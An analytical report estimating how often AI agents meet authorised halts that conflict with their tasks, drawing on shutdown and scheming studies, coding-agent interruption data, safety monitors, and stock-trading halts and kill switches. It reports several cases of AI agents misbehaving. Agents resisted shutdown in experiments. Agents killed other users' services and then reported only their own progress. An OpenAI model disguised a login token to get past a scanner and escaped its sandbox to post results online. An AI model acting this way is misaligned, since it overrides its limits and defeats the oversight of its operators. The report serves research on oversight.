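Critics object to the scenarios. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on scheming by AI models to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, in which enthusiastic researchers relied on anecdotes and lacked proper controls. They argue that many of the newer studies use elaborate fictions that steer the model towards misconduct and close off the alternatives. Such studies show that misconduct is possible but provide little evidence of how common it would be in the real world, because nobody knows whether the model would do the same in a less contrived situation.

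They also think that the behavior looks alarming in large part because of the story around it. A researcher tells a model to answer as many questions as it can and also to shut itself down, and the model wavers between the two. If a model told to recommend one dessert wavered after learning that another was better, the problem would have the same structure, but no one would see it as a threat to humanity. A fair test would therefore include harmless conflicts between instructions as a control.

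*Scheming in the wild (2026)* repeats the criticism that the experiments correspond poorly to real environments, notes that some of the critics had built such experiments themselves, and proposes monitoring real incidents instead. Thorstad adds that the early shutdown finding came from one study of one task in which nothing harmful was at stake. He also reports that researchers at Google DeepMind made the behaviour disappear in three leading models by clarifying the instructions. It also disappeared when they told the models that they were being shut down so that a more capable system could replace them, which is the opposite of what self-preservation would predict.

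Järviniemi and colleagues, who like Summerfield's group work at the UK AI Security Institute, accept much of this criticism. They respond by studying changes in the rate instead of its level. A model that interferes with a shutdown in a scenario designed to make it do so may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or the scenario may simply be one of many prompts that can push a model into almost anything. The rate alone fits both explanations, but removing the threat of shutdown and leaving everything else in place can help to tell them apart, since the threat has a special role only in the first.

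That defence justifies using the experiment to learn about causes, but not using its rate as a forecast. Its authors say it is unclear how well their results carry over to more natural settings. Estimating a count from a relative effect also requires a baseline rate. For example, doubling the odds of failing to stop raises a 1% rate to about 2%, and a 33% rate to about 50%. For a fleet that meets 500 conflicts a year, that means about five more failures in the first case and about 85 more in the second.

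The dessert comparison has less force when the question is whether an agent stops, though it is a good reason not to mistake confusion over instructions for a survival instinct. An operator who halts a trading agent needs it to stop placing orders, and an agent that keeps buying out of confusion does the same damage as one that keeps buying for any other reason.

Models may also behave differently when a scenario looks like a test. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to rate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The developer sessions averaged 0.43 before the order to stop and 0.79 after it, so the interruption made real work look more like a test. But transcripts from actual deployments, in a separate reference set, averaged 0.81. The ratings are too rough to show whether a model would treat the sessions as tests.

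### Changed requests and contested resources

Two other experiments show what happens when something gets in the way of an agent's task but nobody orders the agent to stop. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) built a test called InterruptBench from 165 tasks on websites such as a shop, a forum and a map service. Partway through a task, usually 60% of the way, a simulated user adds a requirement, corrects a mistake or withdraws a detail. Even after withdrawing a detail, the user still wants the rest of the task done.

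Agents often failed to incorporate the change. In one map task, the user gave a new starting point, but the agent left the old one in the form and reported a time for the wrong route. With a single added requirement, Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the six models, completed about 55% of the tasks within 30 further actions, while Mistral Large 3 completed about 23%. In a separate test where users supplied necessary information in up to three instalments, Opus's success rate rose from 5% with none to 42% with all three.

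An agent that overlooks a correction could overlook an order to stop in the same way, so some of what a laboratory records as non-compliance may be poor handling of new messages. InterruptBench does not measure how much, because an agent that abandoned the task when the user sent a message would fail the test.

*CLASHBENCH* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that need a resource another task already holds. In one case, an agent has to start training a model, but a running service occupies the graphics processor. The agent kills the service, starts the training and reports only that training is under way. In another, an agent cancels a team's regular meeting to free a room for a client. The researchers ran 268 such cases with 17 models in three harnesses. In 44.5% of runs, the agent completed its own task and the existing task failed.

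The agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 65% of runs, and in 69% of those they deliberately interfered with the other task anyway. Asking them to avoid affecting existing work reduced the rate of successful takeovers by only about six percentage points, to 38%. Interference was least common (27%) when the two tasks competed for capacity they could share with some loss of performance, and most common (84%) when both needed the same name, path or port. How much an agent would lose by giving way may explain some of that difference, though the resources also differ in other respects.

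This is a useful comparison with the halt of an agent, because the agent must again choose between finishing and leaving something undone. But nobody halts the agent or tells it to give way. The task that stops belongs to someone else, and no authorised person stopped it, so its interruption is not a halt in the sense used here either. If that task belonged to a second agent, a log might record it as a stopped job, and a careless count of halts would include it. The 44.5% figure is also not an estimate of how often agents interfere in this way at work, because Xie and colleagues put a conflict into every case, gave agents the privileges to interfere, and required no approval for their actions. They describe the result as a stress test.

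### What each design holds fixed

The table compares each experiment with the five conditions for a task-versus-halt conflict. Only Munirathinam and Biyani et al. ordered agents to stop. Where researchers made sure a condition held, their results cannot show how often it holds in ordinary work.

| Experiment | Work left | Authorised halt arrives | Agent learns in time | Obeying costs the task | Way to carry on |
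|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biyani and colleagues | Nearly always | Yes; agent can verify it in the main runs | Yes | Yes, except when the task is cancelled | Agent can propose commands, but the harness blocks them |
| Munirathinam | Yes | Order claims authority; agent cannot verify it | Varies with the channel | Yes | Yes, unless the harness enforces the halt |
| Järviniemi and colleagues | Yes | No; some runs contain a threat of replacement | No halt to learn of | No order to obey | Yes |
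| Zou and colleagues | Yes | No; the user changes the request | Learns of the change, not of a halt | No; the user still wants the task done | Yes |
| Xie and colleagues | Yes | No; another task holds the resource | No halt to learn of | No order to obey, but giving way obstructs the task | Yes |

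## How often people and monitors interrupt deployed agents

People often interrupt the coding agents they use, and some developers have published figures on these interruptions. The figures come from real work rather than laboratory tests. But nobody collected them to count cases where an agent had to choose between finishing its task and being halted, and most of the interruptions were not such cases.

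The largest study, published by Anthropic in February 2026, covers late 2025 and early 2026. It uses two sources. The first is Claude Code sessions, which Anthropic can follow from start to finish, so it can see when someone cuts a turn short. The second is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that agents made through Anthropic's public API, which customers' software uses to reach the company's models. Anthropic can't reliably link those calls into sessions, so they show what agents do in different industries but not how often anyone stops them.

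Claude itself assigned the labels, such as the reason for an interruption or the industry a tool call belonged to. The researchers checked the labels against internal data where they could, but they could not read the underlying sessions because of privacy constraints.

### Interruption rates in coding

New users, with about 10 sessions behind them, interrupted Claude Code in about 5% of turns, and experienced users did so in about 9%. Claude Code asks for approval before each action by default. New users used automatic approval for all actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Someone who approves every step has less need to interrupt. The 5% figure may not include some halts, because a new user can also stop the work by rejecting an action.

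The median turn lasted around 45 seconds, and this barely changed over the period. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then declined somewhat.

Users interrupted agents at a similar rate in a public dataset of developer sessions, described in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). Biyani and colleagues used this dataset for one of their three test settings. By September 2026 it held almost 18,000 sessions and 229,000 user prompts from more than 700 software projects. Users interrupted about 4.5% of turns. The rate was stable over time but ranged from 3.5% to 5.2% depending on how much of the final code the agent had written. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes.

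The developers in this dataset chose to publish their logs, and about 16% of the sessions come from a single project, which belongs to the company whose tool records them. More seriously for counting halts, the tool publishes a session only when the developer saves some code from it. The dataset therefore omits sessions in which the user abandoned all of the agent's output, and those are the sessions in which an interruption is most likely to have ended the task. It does include a few sessions that an interruption ended. When Baumann and colleagues read the 50 sessions that a model had rated least successful, one of the most common failures was an interruption that ended the session before the agent had delivered anything meaningful.

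The same users objected to finished work far more often than they interrupted work in progress. After about 46% of prompts, they corrected the agent, rejected what it had done or reported that it didn't work. These objections aren't halts, because the agent had already ended its turn. Baumann and colleagues also give a combined figure of 50.2% for interruptions and objections, which is about eleven times the rate of halts alone.

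### How many interruptions resemble a halt

Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. The table applies the published share for each reason to the two interruption rates. Anthropic published only one set of shares for all users, so the table assumes that new and experienced users interrupt for the same reasons, which may be false.

| Reason for interrupting | Share | Per 1,000 turns, new users | Per 1,000 turns, experienced users | Might end the agent's task? |
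|---|---|---|---|---|
| To supply missing context or corrections | 32% | 16 | 29 | No |
| Agent was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% | 8.5 | 15 | Sometimes |
| User had enough help to go on alone | 7% | 3.5 | 6 | Yes |
| User wanted to take the next step | 7% | 3.5 | 6 | Yes |
| To change the requirements | 5% | 2.5 | 4.5 | No |
| Reasons not listed | 32% | 16 | 29 | Unknown |

The three reasons that might end the task account for 31% of interruptions. Experienced users interrupt 9% of turns, so they interrupt for one of these reasons in about 2.8% of turns (0.31 × 9%). For new users, the figure is about 1.6%. If the same 31% share applied to SWE-chat's 4.5% interruption rate, the figure would be 1.4%.

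The 2.8% is a rough upper estimate that covers only the reasons Anthropic lists. Anthropic says the list is not exhaustive, and unlisted reasons account for almost a third of interruptions. If all of those interruptions also ended the task, the figure for experienced users would rise to 5.7%. That seems unlikely, but the published data don't rule it out.

Interruption rates may be easier to picture per session. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that a typical one had about four turns, each leading to around 10 actions by the agent. At 2.8% per turn, an experienced user would make about 11 halt-like interruptions in 100 sessions. SWE-chat has a lower rate per turn but longer sessions, averaging almost 13 prompts, so the same calculation gives about 18 per 100 sessions. The comparison is loose because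 the first figure uses a typical session and the second an average. Still, which dataset shows more frequent halts depends on whether they are counted per turn or per session.

### Why few of these are conflicts

A halt-like interruption makes an agent choose between finishing its task and being halted only if complying would mean leaving the task unfinished and the agent has a way to carry on anyway. Most halt-like interruptions probably don't meet both conditions.

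Users who interrupt because they have had enough help already have what they wanted. Others take the next step themselves, such as testing or deploying the code, and so finish the task by hand. In that case, whether the agent has lost its task depends on the wording, as it did for the battery agent. The work gets done in both cases, so these interruptions most resemble the cancellation notices in the experiments by Biyani and colleagues, which models rarely disobeyed.

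The largest of the three groups, at 17%, includes both agents that were slow or hanging and agents that were "excessive". If the agent is slow or hanging, the user probably still wants the result and will try again. The "excessive" cases are closer to a conflict. If a developer asks for a one-line repair, sees the agent rewriting three files and stops it, the agent has unfinished work and an apparent reason to continue. Anthropic doesn't give the split between the two kinds of case.

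Some interruptions in the SWE-chat sessions also look like halts in a log but are actually redirections. In one session, a user asked for a change to a project's introductory file, and the agent began running installation commands instead. The user interrupted and then repeated the original request word for word. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last tool call was the one that presents a finished plan, although that call makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls. Baumann and colleagues conclude that users often redirect an agent just as it is about to execute its plan. Little work is lost at that point, because the agent hasn't changed any code yet.

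The other obstacle is that these data count an interruption only if it ends the turn. In every case the harness stopped the model, which could not refuse. If a user typed "please stop" while the agent was running and the agent carried on, the turn would not count as interrupted. The published rates therefore include only halts that an agent could not defy.

The figures give a good idea of how often people halt a working agent, but a poor idea of how often stopping leaves the task unfinished. They put the agent's chance of carrying on near zero, so under the earlier formula the expected number of conflicts from these interruptions is close to zero. The 2.8% would be a fair estimate of conflicts only for a product in which all these halts arrived as messages and obeying always left the task unfinished.

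### Longer runs

A longer run allows more time for a halt and usually puts more work at stake. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study of Codex, reports that on June 11, 2026, the median OpenAI employee who used Codex had it running for 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile, employees ran about 71 hours of agent turns a day, which is possible only with several agents at once. That figure had grown by nearly 88% since early April.

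These hours imply that a halt at a random time of day would have at most about a 10% chance (2.5/24) of interrupting the median employee's agent. The employee at the 99th percentile has three agents working at any moment, on average, so stopping everything on that person's account would halt about three tasks.

OpenAI's staff are not typical Codex users, because they have no usage limits and know the tool unusually well. Outside the company, about two-thirds of users never ran two agents at once during the week that Johnston and colleagues studied. But outside users are delegating larger tasks. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual users sent at least one request that a model estimated would take an experienced person eight hours or more. In May 2026, 25.6% did. An agent may need far less time than a person for the same task.

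Johnston and colleagues report running times but no interruption rate, and it is hard to derive one from the studies that do report a rate. Nine interruptions per 100 turns of 45 seconds would come to about seven an hour, or more than five in a 45-minute run. That must be too high for long runs. The 45 seconds is a median, and a few very long turns make the average longer. People also presumably watch a 45-minute run less closely than a 45-second one. And because an interruption cuts a turn short, the turns that last longest are disproportionately ones that nobody stopped.

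Anthropic's February study offers indirect and mixed evidence on this question. Users interrupted Claude Code more often on more complex tasks. But among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Perhaps people stop a better agent less often and then give it harder work. Nobody has published interruption rates by length of run, which would settle the question.

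The bigger gap is in data on agents that run unattended. Johnston and colleagues excluded turns that ran as part of a batch script. Anthropic excluded non-interactive use from its analysis of 400,000 sessions, though it acknowledged that such use is a substantial share of activity. Baumann and colleagues filtered out sessions that appeared to come from automated bots. So the published figures describe agents with a person nearby, while much of the work in trading, dispatch and publishing could run as batch jobs, with nobody there to interrupt a job that looks slow.

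### Why the rates don't transfer to trading or dispatch

Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's API sample. Finance, sales, customer service, e-commerce and business intelligence account for no more than a few percent each. Anthropic sampled individual calls, so an agent that edits files hundreds of times is more likely to appear in the sample than one that sends a single order. Software's share of agents or of tasks is therefore probably smaller than its share of calls.

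One group of calls in the sample consists of cryptocurrency trades that agents make on their own for profit. Claude gave the group an average autonomy score of 7.7 out of 10, among the highest in the study. Anthropic can't tell whether the trades took place, and some may have been simulations, so the sample shows that people are building or testing trading agents but not how many of those agents trade real money.

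Applying the 2.8% rate from coding to another workflow would mean little, because the result depends on how often the agent takes a turn. The earlier hypothetical battery agent takes one turn an hour, or 8,760 a year, so a 2.8% rate would give 245 halts a year. If its operator set it to take a turn every 15 minutes, the same rate would give 981, even though the grid operator sent no more orders than before.

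The reasons for halting also differ. A developer usually interrupts a coding agent because of something the agent did or failed to do. An exchange pauses trading in a share because its price moved, and a grid operator changes an instruction because supply or demand shifted. The frequency of those halts therefore has to come from market and grid records.

Developers can also wait to review code until the agent finishes, because they can run the tests and throw the result away. Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to oversee because people can test and compare it before releasing it, and that supervision may develop more slowly or take a different form where checking the work needs as much expertise as doing it. If a trading agent buys shares, the purchase has already happened by the time a supervisor reviews it at the end of the turn. Supervisors of trading agents might therefore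 interrupt more often, or they might equally set strict limits beforehand and hardly ever interrupt.

Stopping an agent probably does more harm outside coding. A developer who interrupts a coding agent can restart it an hour later with the files unchanged, but an agent that dispatches a battery can't recover the sales it misses during the evening peak. Interruption rates from coding could therefore overstate how often a dispatch agent is halted and understate how often a halt makes it fail. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

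People watching an agent may also interrupt it less often when the work is more demanding. In the API sample, a human appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper estimates, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

### Pauses by automated monitors

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an automated monitor that the company built for an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. The monitor reviews the whole course of a session for signs that the model is getting around a restriction. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm is false.

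OpenAI built the monitor after the model repeatedly worked around obstacles. In one case, a scanner detected a login token and blocked the model, so the model split the token into two disguised fragments and reassembled them later. In another, the model spent an hour finding a weakness in its closed environment, then used that weakness to post results to a public website.

By March 2026 OpenAI was using its most powerful models to review 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, but the alerts from that system record misbehaviour, not halts. OpenAI has not published how often its newer monitor pauses a session. It says only that the first version was deliberately conservative and that it has since tuned the system to reduce unnecessary interruptions. This implies that false alarms were common enough to be a nuisance.

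False alarms could easily make up most of a monitor's pauses. Suppose a monitor reviews 100,000 sessions, the agent misbehaves in 10 of them, and the monitor catches all 10 but also flags one in every 1,000 harmless sessions. It would pause about 110 sessions, about 100 of them harmless. In most of those 100, the pause would only delay the task, because the user can resume it.

The other ten agents may be likelier than most to ignore an order to stop, because an agent caught circumventing a restriction has already put its task ahead of a rule. Suppose, again with invented figures, that harmless agents ignore 1% of orders and misbehaving ones ignore half. If the monitor only sent a message, about six of the 110 agents would carry on, five of them from the group of ten. The conditional rate would be 5.5%, although a test on ordinary sessions would have put it at about 1%. Multiplying an exposure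 rate by a conditional rate from the laboratory is valid only if halts are unrelated to how agents behave, but monitors are designed to halt agents that misbehave.

OpenAI's monitor can pause the session, so the agent has no turn in which to object. A conflict would arise only if the agent found a way past the pause. OpenAI reported in July that it had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access to the model.

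OpenAI introduced a slower procedure for training and testing that relies on people. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags concerning activity. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The procedure covers training and evaluation runs that use tools, for models above a certain capability, and all tool use by the company's Astra model.

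Together, the two periods allow up to an hour between detecting a problem and halting the agent. In ordinary coding, fewer than one turn in 1,000 lasts that long, so the agent would almost always have finished before the pause. But OpenAI says the work of long-running models can last days or even weeks, so a pause could still interrupt it. Staff who are still unsure after 30 minutes are supposed to pause the run, which makes halts more likely.

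A company can also halt many agents at once for reasons unrelated to any particular session. After a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It then reviewed the affected work item by item, and some of it was still on hold in August. This was an authorised halt, but it stopped the models from producing any output, so an agent in the middle of a task had no way to carry on.

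### When a monitor replaces the model

Some monitors switch models instead of pausing the work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes small automated classifiers that check for requests on sensitive subjects. When a classifier flags a request, the system passes it to a less capable fallback model, Claude Opus 5. An agent running on Fable 5 could therefore be replaced in the middle of its task.

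At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards behind these switches trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average, according to crypto.news' *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 with new safeguards*. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw the model fall back in roughly 8% of the tasks in its benchmark index. The figures count different units and cover different work, so they don't contradict each other.

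The rates can also change abruptly. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, and in August an update to the classifier cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. After the update, an agent that answers everyday health questions would have been switched to the weaker model far less often while doing the same work. An agent working on drug development would have seen a smaller drop, because the system still sends requests about subjects such as toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model.

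A fallback is not a halt if the second model finishes the job. API customers of Fable 5 who have not enabled the fallback get a refusal, and their task may well stop. Either way, the classifier acts on the request from outside the model, and the model receives no order that it could disobey. Counting every trigger as a halt would add as many as five events per 100 sessions, compared with the 11 halt-like interruptions estimated for experienced users, but none of these events would require the model to choose between finishing the task and being halted.

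## How often trading is halted while orders are being executed

US stock exchanges record every pause in trading, so these pauses are easier to count than interruptions of coding agents. But the published totals don't measure how many pauses an agent encounters, which depends on the shares it trades and how long its orders stay open.

### How a large order is split

A fund that wants 200,000 shares rarely buys them all at once, because such a large order would use up the shares on offer near the current price and push the price up. Instead, a trader or a program splits the order into small lots and sends them over several hours. The simplest method is to send equal lots at equal intervals. Another is to send larger lots at times of day when more shares usually trade, so that the fund's buying stands out less.

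The regular US trading day runs from 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m., or 390 minutes, so a program that spreads an order for 200,000 shares evenly over the day buys about 513 a minute. A five-minute pause delays the purchase of about 2,600 shares. If three hours remain, the program can catch up by making each later lot about 3% larger.

The order stays open all day, but each lot may fill within seconds. A pause can therefore interrupt the task even when no lot is waiting at the exchange, and a count of interrupted lots would not include that pause.

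### From a price band to a pause

The five-minute trading pauses described earlier follow the limit up-limit down (LULD) rule. According to the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), if a large company's shares averaged $25 over the past five minutes, their price band is $23.75 to $26.25, or 5% either way. The band moves only when that average has changed by at least 1%. Most other shares above $3 have bands of 10% either way, and cheaper shares have wider bands.

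If the best bid reaches $26.25 or the best offer falls to $23.75, the share enters a limit state. If traders fill or cancel the orders at that price within 15 seconds, normal trading resumes. Otherwise, trading in the share pauses.

The rule covers every venue that trades these shares, including those that brokers run, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026).

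The Operating Committee counted 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses in 2025, so only 11.1% of limit states ended in a pause. Counting every limit state as a halt would overstate the number of halts about ninefold.

Pauses rose 22.5% from 2024, after a 12.8% rise the year before, so the 2025 rate may be too low for later years. The mean was 43.1 pauses a day, but the median was 37, because a few turbulent days had far more than usual. Pauses were also much more frequent just after the market opened:

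| Time of day | Pauses in 2025 | Length of period | Pauses in the year per minute of the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:30 to 9:45 | 1,823 | 15 minutes | 122 |
| 9:45 to 3:35 | 8,577 | 350 minutes | 25 |
| 3:35 to 4:00 | 363 | 25 minutes | 15 |

The rate of pauses is low at the end of the day partly because the rule doubles the price bands for large companies and for shares under $3 during the last 25 minutes. A pause during those minutes is the most likely to make an agent miss its deadline.

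### The rate for a single share

Dividing the number of shares in a group by the group's pauses per day gives the average number of share-days per pause. A share-day is one share listed for one trading day.

Across about 1,012 large companies in the S&P 500 or Russell 1000, there were about 0.4 trading pauses a day in total, so trading in a typical share was paused roughly once every 2,500 trading days, or once every ten years. Across about 4,434 smaller companies with shares priced at $3 or more, there were about 30.6 pauses a day, or one for a typical share roughly every 145 trading days, which is once or twice a year.

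The large-company figure is imprecise because the Operating Committee rounds its averages to one decimal place. The 0.4 is the sum of 0.2 before 9:45, 0.2 from then until 3:35, and 0.0 after that. Each of these three averages could be off by up to 0.05, so the true rate could be between one pause per 1,800 share-days and one per 3,400. Another table in the same report, which sorts share-days by volatility, implies about 92 pauses in 253,326 share-days, or one per 2,750.

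The source's figures are also inconsistent: the group averages add up to 46.4 pauses a day, but the average for the whole market is 43.1. The error is probably in the figures for shares priced between 75 cents and $3, whose midday average jumped from 2.3 to 6 in a year and exactly equals the figure given for the 90th percentile. The rate for smaller companies may also be slightly off, because the Operating Committee puts about 65% of all pauses in that group, which would mean one pause per 158 share-days instead of 145.

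A more serious problem is that most shares almost never pause on an ordinary day. Among smaller companies at all share prices, the most volatile 3.5% of share-days had about 0.19 pauses each and accounted for about 95% of the group's pauses, though with rounding the figure could be as low as about 89%. This comparison exaggerates how predictable pauses are, because the price jump that triggers a pause also makes the day more volatile. Still, an agent that seeks out fast-moving shares will meet far more pauses than average.

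### An agent that works 200 orders a day

Suppose an agent works 200 orders a day, each for a different share, and keeps every order open all day. In large-company shares, it would encounter about 0.08 pauses a day (200/2,500), or about 20 in a year of 250 trading days. In smaller-company shares, it would encounter about 1.4 a day, or 345 a year. If all 200 smaller-company shares were having one of their most volatile days, it would encounter about 38 pauses that day.

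The number is lower for an order that is open for only part of the day, and it depends on when the order is open as well as for how long. The table counts pauses that begin while an order is open, on the assumption that pauses between 9:45 and 3:35 are evenly spread.

| When each order is open | Pauses a year, large companies | Pauses a year, smaller companies |
|---|---|---|
| All day | 20 | 345 |
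| 9:30 to 10:30 | 11 | 96 |
| Noon to 1:00 | 2 | 46 |
| 3:00 to 4:00 | 1 | 41 |

An order for a few shares usually fills almost at once, so trading will rarely pause while it is open. The order is more likely to arrive during a pause that has already started. A five-minute pause takes up 1/78 of the trading day, so an order sent at a random time for a random smaller-company share has about a 1 in 11,000 chance of arriving during one. For a large-company share, the chance is about 1 in 200,000. An agent that sends 200 orders a day for smaller-company shares at random times would encounter about four pauses a year.

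These figures assume that the agent chooses shares without regard to how likely trading in them is to pause, and that each order is for a different share. If the agent instead has ten orders in each of 20 shares, the average number of interrupted orders stays the same, but each pause interrupts ten at once.

### Market-wide and overnight halts

The LULD counts leave out halts for other reasons, such as when a company is about to release important news. They also leave out circuit breakers that stop the whole stock market. According to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2020), trading stops for 15 minutes if the market falls 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m., and for the rest of the day if it falls 20% at any time.

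Market-wide halts are rare, but circuit breakers halted trading four times in March 2020. Each halt would interrupt all 200 of the agent's orders. Pauses in the shares of individual large companies would take ten years to interrupt that many. A 20% fall in the market would stop trading for the rest of the day, so the agent could not finish any remaining orders due that day.

Overnight trading could bring longer halts. When the Operating Committee reported in May 2026, US exchanges were due to begin trading overnight in December. Under the rules the exchanges proposed to the SEC, a share halted between 9:00 p.m. and 4:00 a.m. would stay halted until at least 4:00 a.m., and exchanges would reject new orders for it. A halt at 10:00 p.m. would therefore last at least six hours, more than 70 times as long as a daytime pause. An order with no deadline before morning could still be completed afterward.

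Regulators may also add halts aimed at AI. According to a report carried by Euronext, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in a June 2026 speech that the bank was considering circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Whether such a measure made agents choose between finishing a task and being halted would depend on its design. A switch that blocked orders at the exchange would leave agents running but unable to trade there, whereas an instruction to firms to stop their agents could reach some agents as a message.

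### Cancelled orders and kill switches

The people who run a trading agent can stop it without waiting for the exchange, most simply by canceling the order. If an agent is buying 200,000 shares and the fund's manager tells it that the fund no longer wants them, the agent must abandon its original task to comply, and it may still be able to send more lots. But the manager has withdrawn the goal as well as ordered a stop. In the experiments by Biyani and colleagues, models complied with such cancellations more readily than with most other halts.

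Official counts of cancelled orders would greatly overstate these cases. The SEC publishes ratios of cancellations to trades, but most cancellations are a normal part of trading. For example, a program that splits a large order may cancel a waiting lot and resubmit it at a new price many times an hour to help complete the order, without anyone having halted the task.

A kill switch blocks a trader's new orders, cancels its waiting ones, or does both. US and EU rules differ on whether firms must have one:

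- **United States.** The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, applies to brokers that trade on an exchange or give customers access to one. They must have controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits and orders that appear to be mistakes. The rule does not require a kill switch as such.
- **European Union.** Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately, at every venue they use. They must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. A companion regulation, 2017/584, requires trading venues to have a kill switch of their own.

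The EU definition of algorithmic trading would probably cover a firm whose language model decides the timing and price of orders. Neither the EU rules nor the US rule requires firms to publish how often they use these controls. A firm could estimate the number from its own logs, but it would need to separate automatic rejections of single orders from decisions to stop an agent. If a broker rejects one oversized order, the agent can legitimately send a smaller one.

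A broker's kill switch seldom makes an agent choose between finishing an order and stopping, because the agent can no longer trade through that broker. But if an agent has access to two brokers and the first blocks it on the fund's instructions, it could send the remaining lots through the second. To prevent this, the fund would need to block both connections or rely on the agent to stop.

Many exchanges also offer a setting that cancels a firm's waiting orders if its connection drops. This is meant to prevent orders from trading while nobody can control them, though the agent may lose its place in the queue. Once the connection returns, the agent can normally submit the orders again without defying anyone, so these cancellations aren't conflicts between finishing a task and being halted. The same is true of most computing jobs that fail because of a broken server.

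Switching off an agent may not cancel the orders it has already submitted. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, which sets terms for employees testing an early version of the broker's own agent, states that disabling the agent prevents new instructions but leaves submitted orders in place. Disabling an agent while it is sending a series of small orders would therefore stop the task, though a single large order it had already submitted might still be filled. The terms for customers may differ.

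### Recalled payments

Timing matters in the same way for payments. Suppose an agent pays a company's suppliers each Friday by sending the bank a batch of 300 payments. If it has prepared 200 when the treasurer orders it to stop, it still has work left and could send the batch anyway. If the treasurer recalls the batch an hour after the agent has sent it and ended its turn, there is no task left to halt.

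Payment systems usually deal with payments that have already been made. In the US network for bank transfers such as payroll, the sender can reverse a batch within five banking days of settlement for errors such as duplicate payments or wrong amounts. In the European system for euro transfers, a bank generally has ten business days to request the return of a payment made twice or sent because of a technical fault. The money may not come back if the recipient's bank refuses.

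A total of recalled payments would therefore consist mostly of tasks that agents or older programs had already finished, and would include few batches that someone stopped halfway. The main exception is an agent whose job is to make sure suppliers get paid. It could treat a recalled payment as unfinished work and send it again, so the recall would meet all five conditions if the agent was still running.

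### Where language-model agents place orders

Computers have executed large share orders for decades, but most of these programs are not AI agents in the sense used here. A conventional execution algorithm follows a fixed schedule or formula. It reads prices and trading volumes, and it stops when its operator cancels the order or its code reaches a stopping rule. It cannot respond to a message from the risk desk telling it to stop by buying the remaining shares first.

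The clearest public evidence of language-model agents placing orders comes from brokers that serve individuals. Finance Magnates' *Claude Powers Nine of Ten Broker AI Agents* reports that packaged products for this barely existed in mid-2025, but ten brokers and trading platforms offered them by June 2026. Some products only let the agent see an account, some require the customer to approve each order, and others let the agent trade on its own. Only the last kind clearly gives an agent the means to keep trading after someone tells it to stop.

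Robinhood publishes the most figures. In its second-quarter results, carried by Mondo Visione, the broker said that nearly 100,000 customers had opened accounts for agents and that these accounts held over $100 million, or about $1,000 each. Roberts reported more than 150,000 accounts by late September, when the broker opened its own agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers. In the earlier version, customers had to connect an agent themselves.

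Roberts also reported that agents were "transacting" on the platform nearly 30 million times a day. Spread over 150,000 accounts, that would be about 200 per account each day, which is implausible for share trades in accounts of that size. The figure more likely counts tool calls. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists ten tools. Only one places orders and one cancels them, while the others do things like look up prices, check an account or simulate an order. Treating the 30 million as orders could therefore overstate exposure many times over.

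Agents trading for these small accounts are also unlike the agent that works 200 orders all day. Buying $200 of Ford shares takes moments, so a pause would seldom interrupt the purchase. A pause would be more likely to interrupt an agent that waits for a particular price or trades continuously. The broker's own agents can run "loops" that check the market on a schedule or pursue a strategy overnight.

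Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* says its agents need a customer's approval for each trade by default. A customer who declines a trade halts it before the broker receives the order. An agent that connects from outside may have permission to trade without approval, according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*. The proportion of accounts with approvals off would be more useful for estimating how often conflicts occur than the total number of accounts.

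There is less evidence that banks and fund managers use language-model agents to execute large orders. Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* describes discussions between brokers and FINRA, the industry body that oversees them in the US. It lists "trade execution agents" among the types of agent that firms are beginning to explore, but gives no numbers.

Surveys of finance firms show wider use of agents but rarely identify the ones that trade. The report carried by Euronext cites a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance in which 52% of firms already used agentic AI. Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large firms in July and August and found that six (30%) used agents and another five (25%) were testing them, according to The Standard's *SFC to offer additional guidance on agentic AI adoption* (2026). An agent that summarises documents would count the same as one that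 buys shares.

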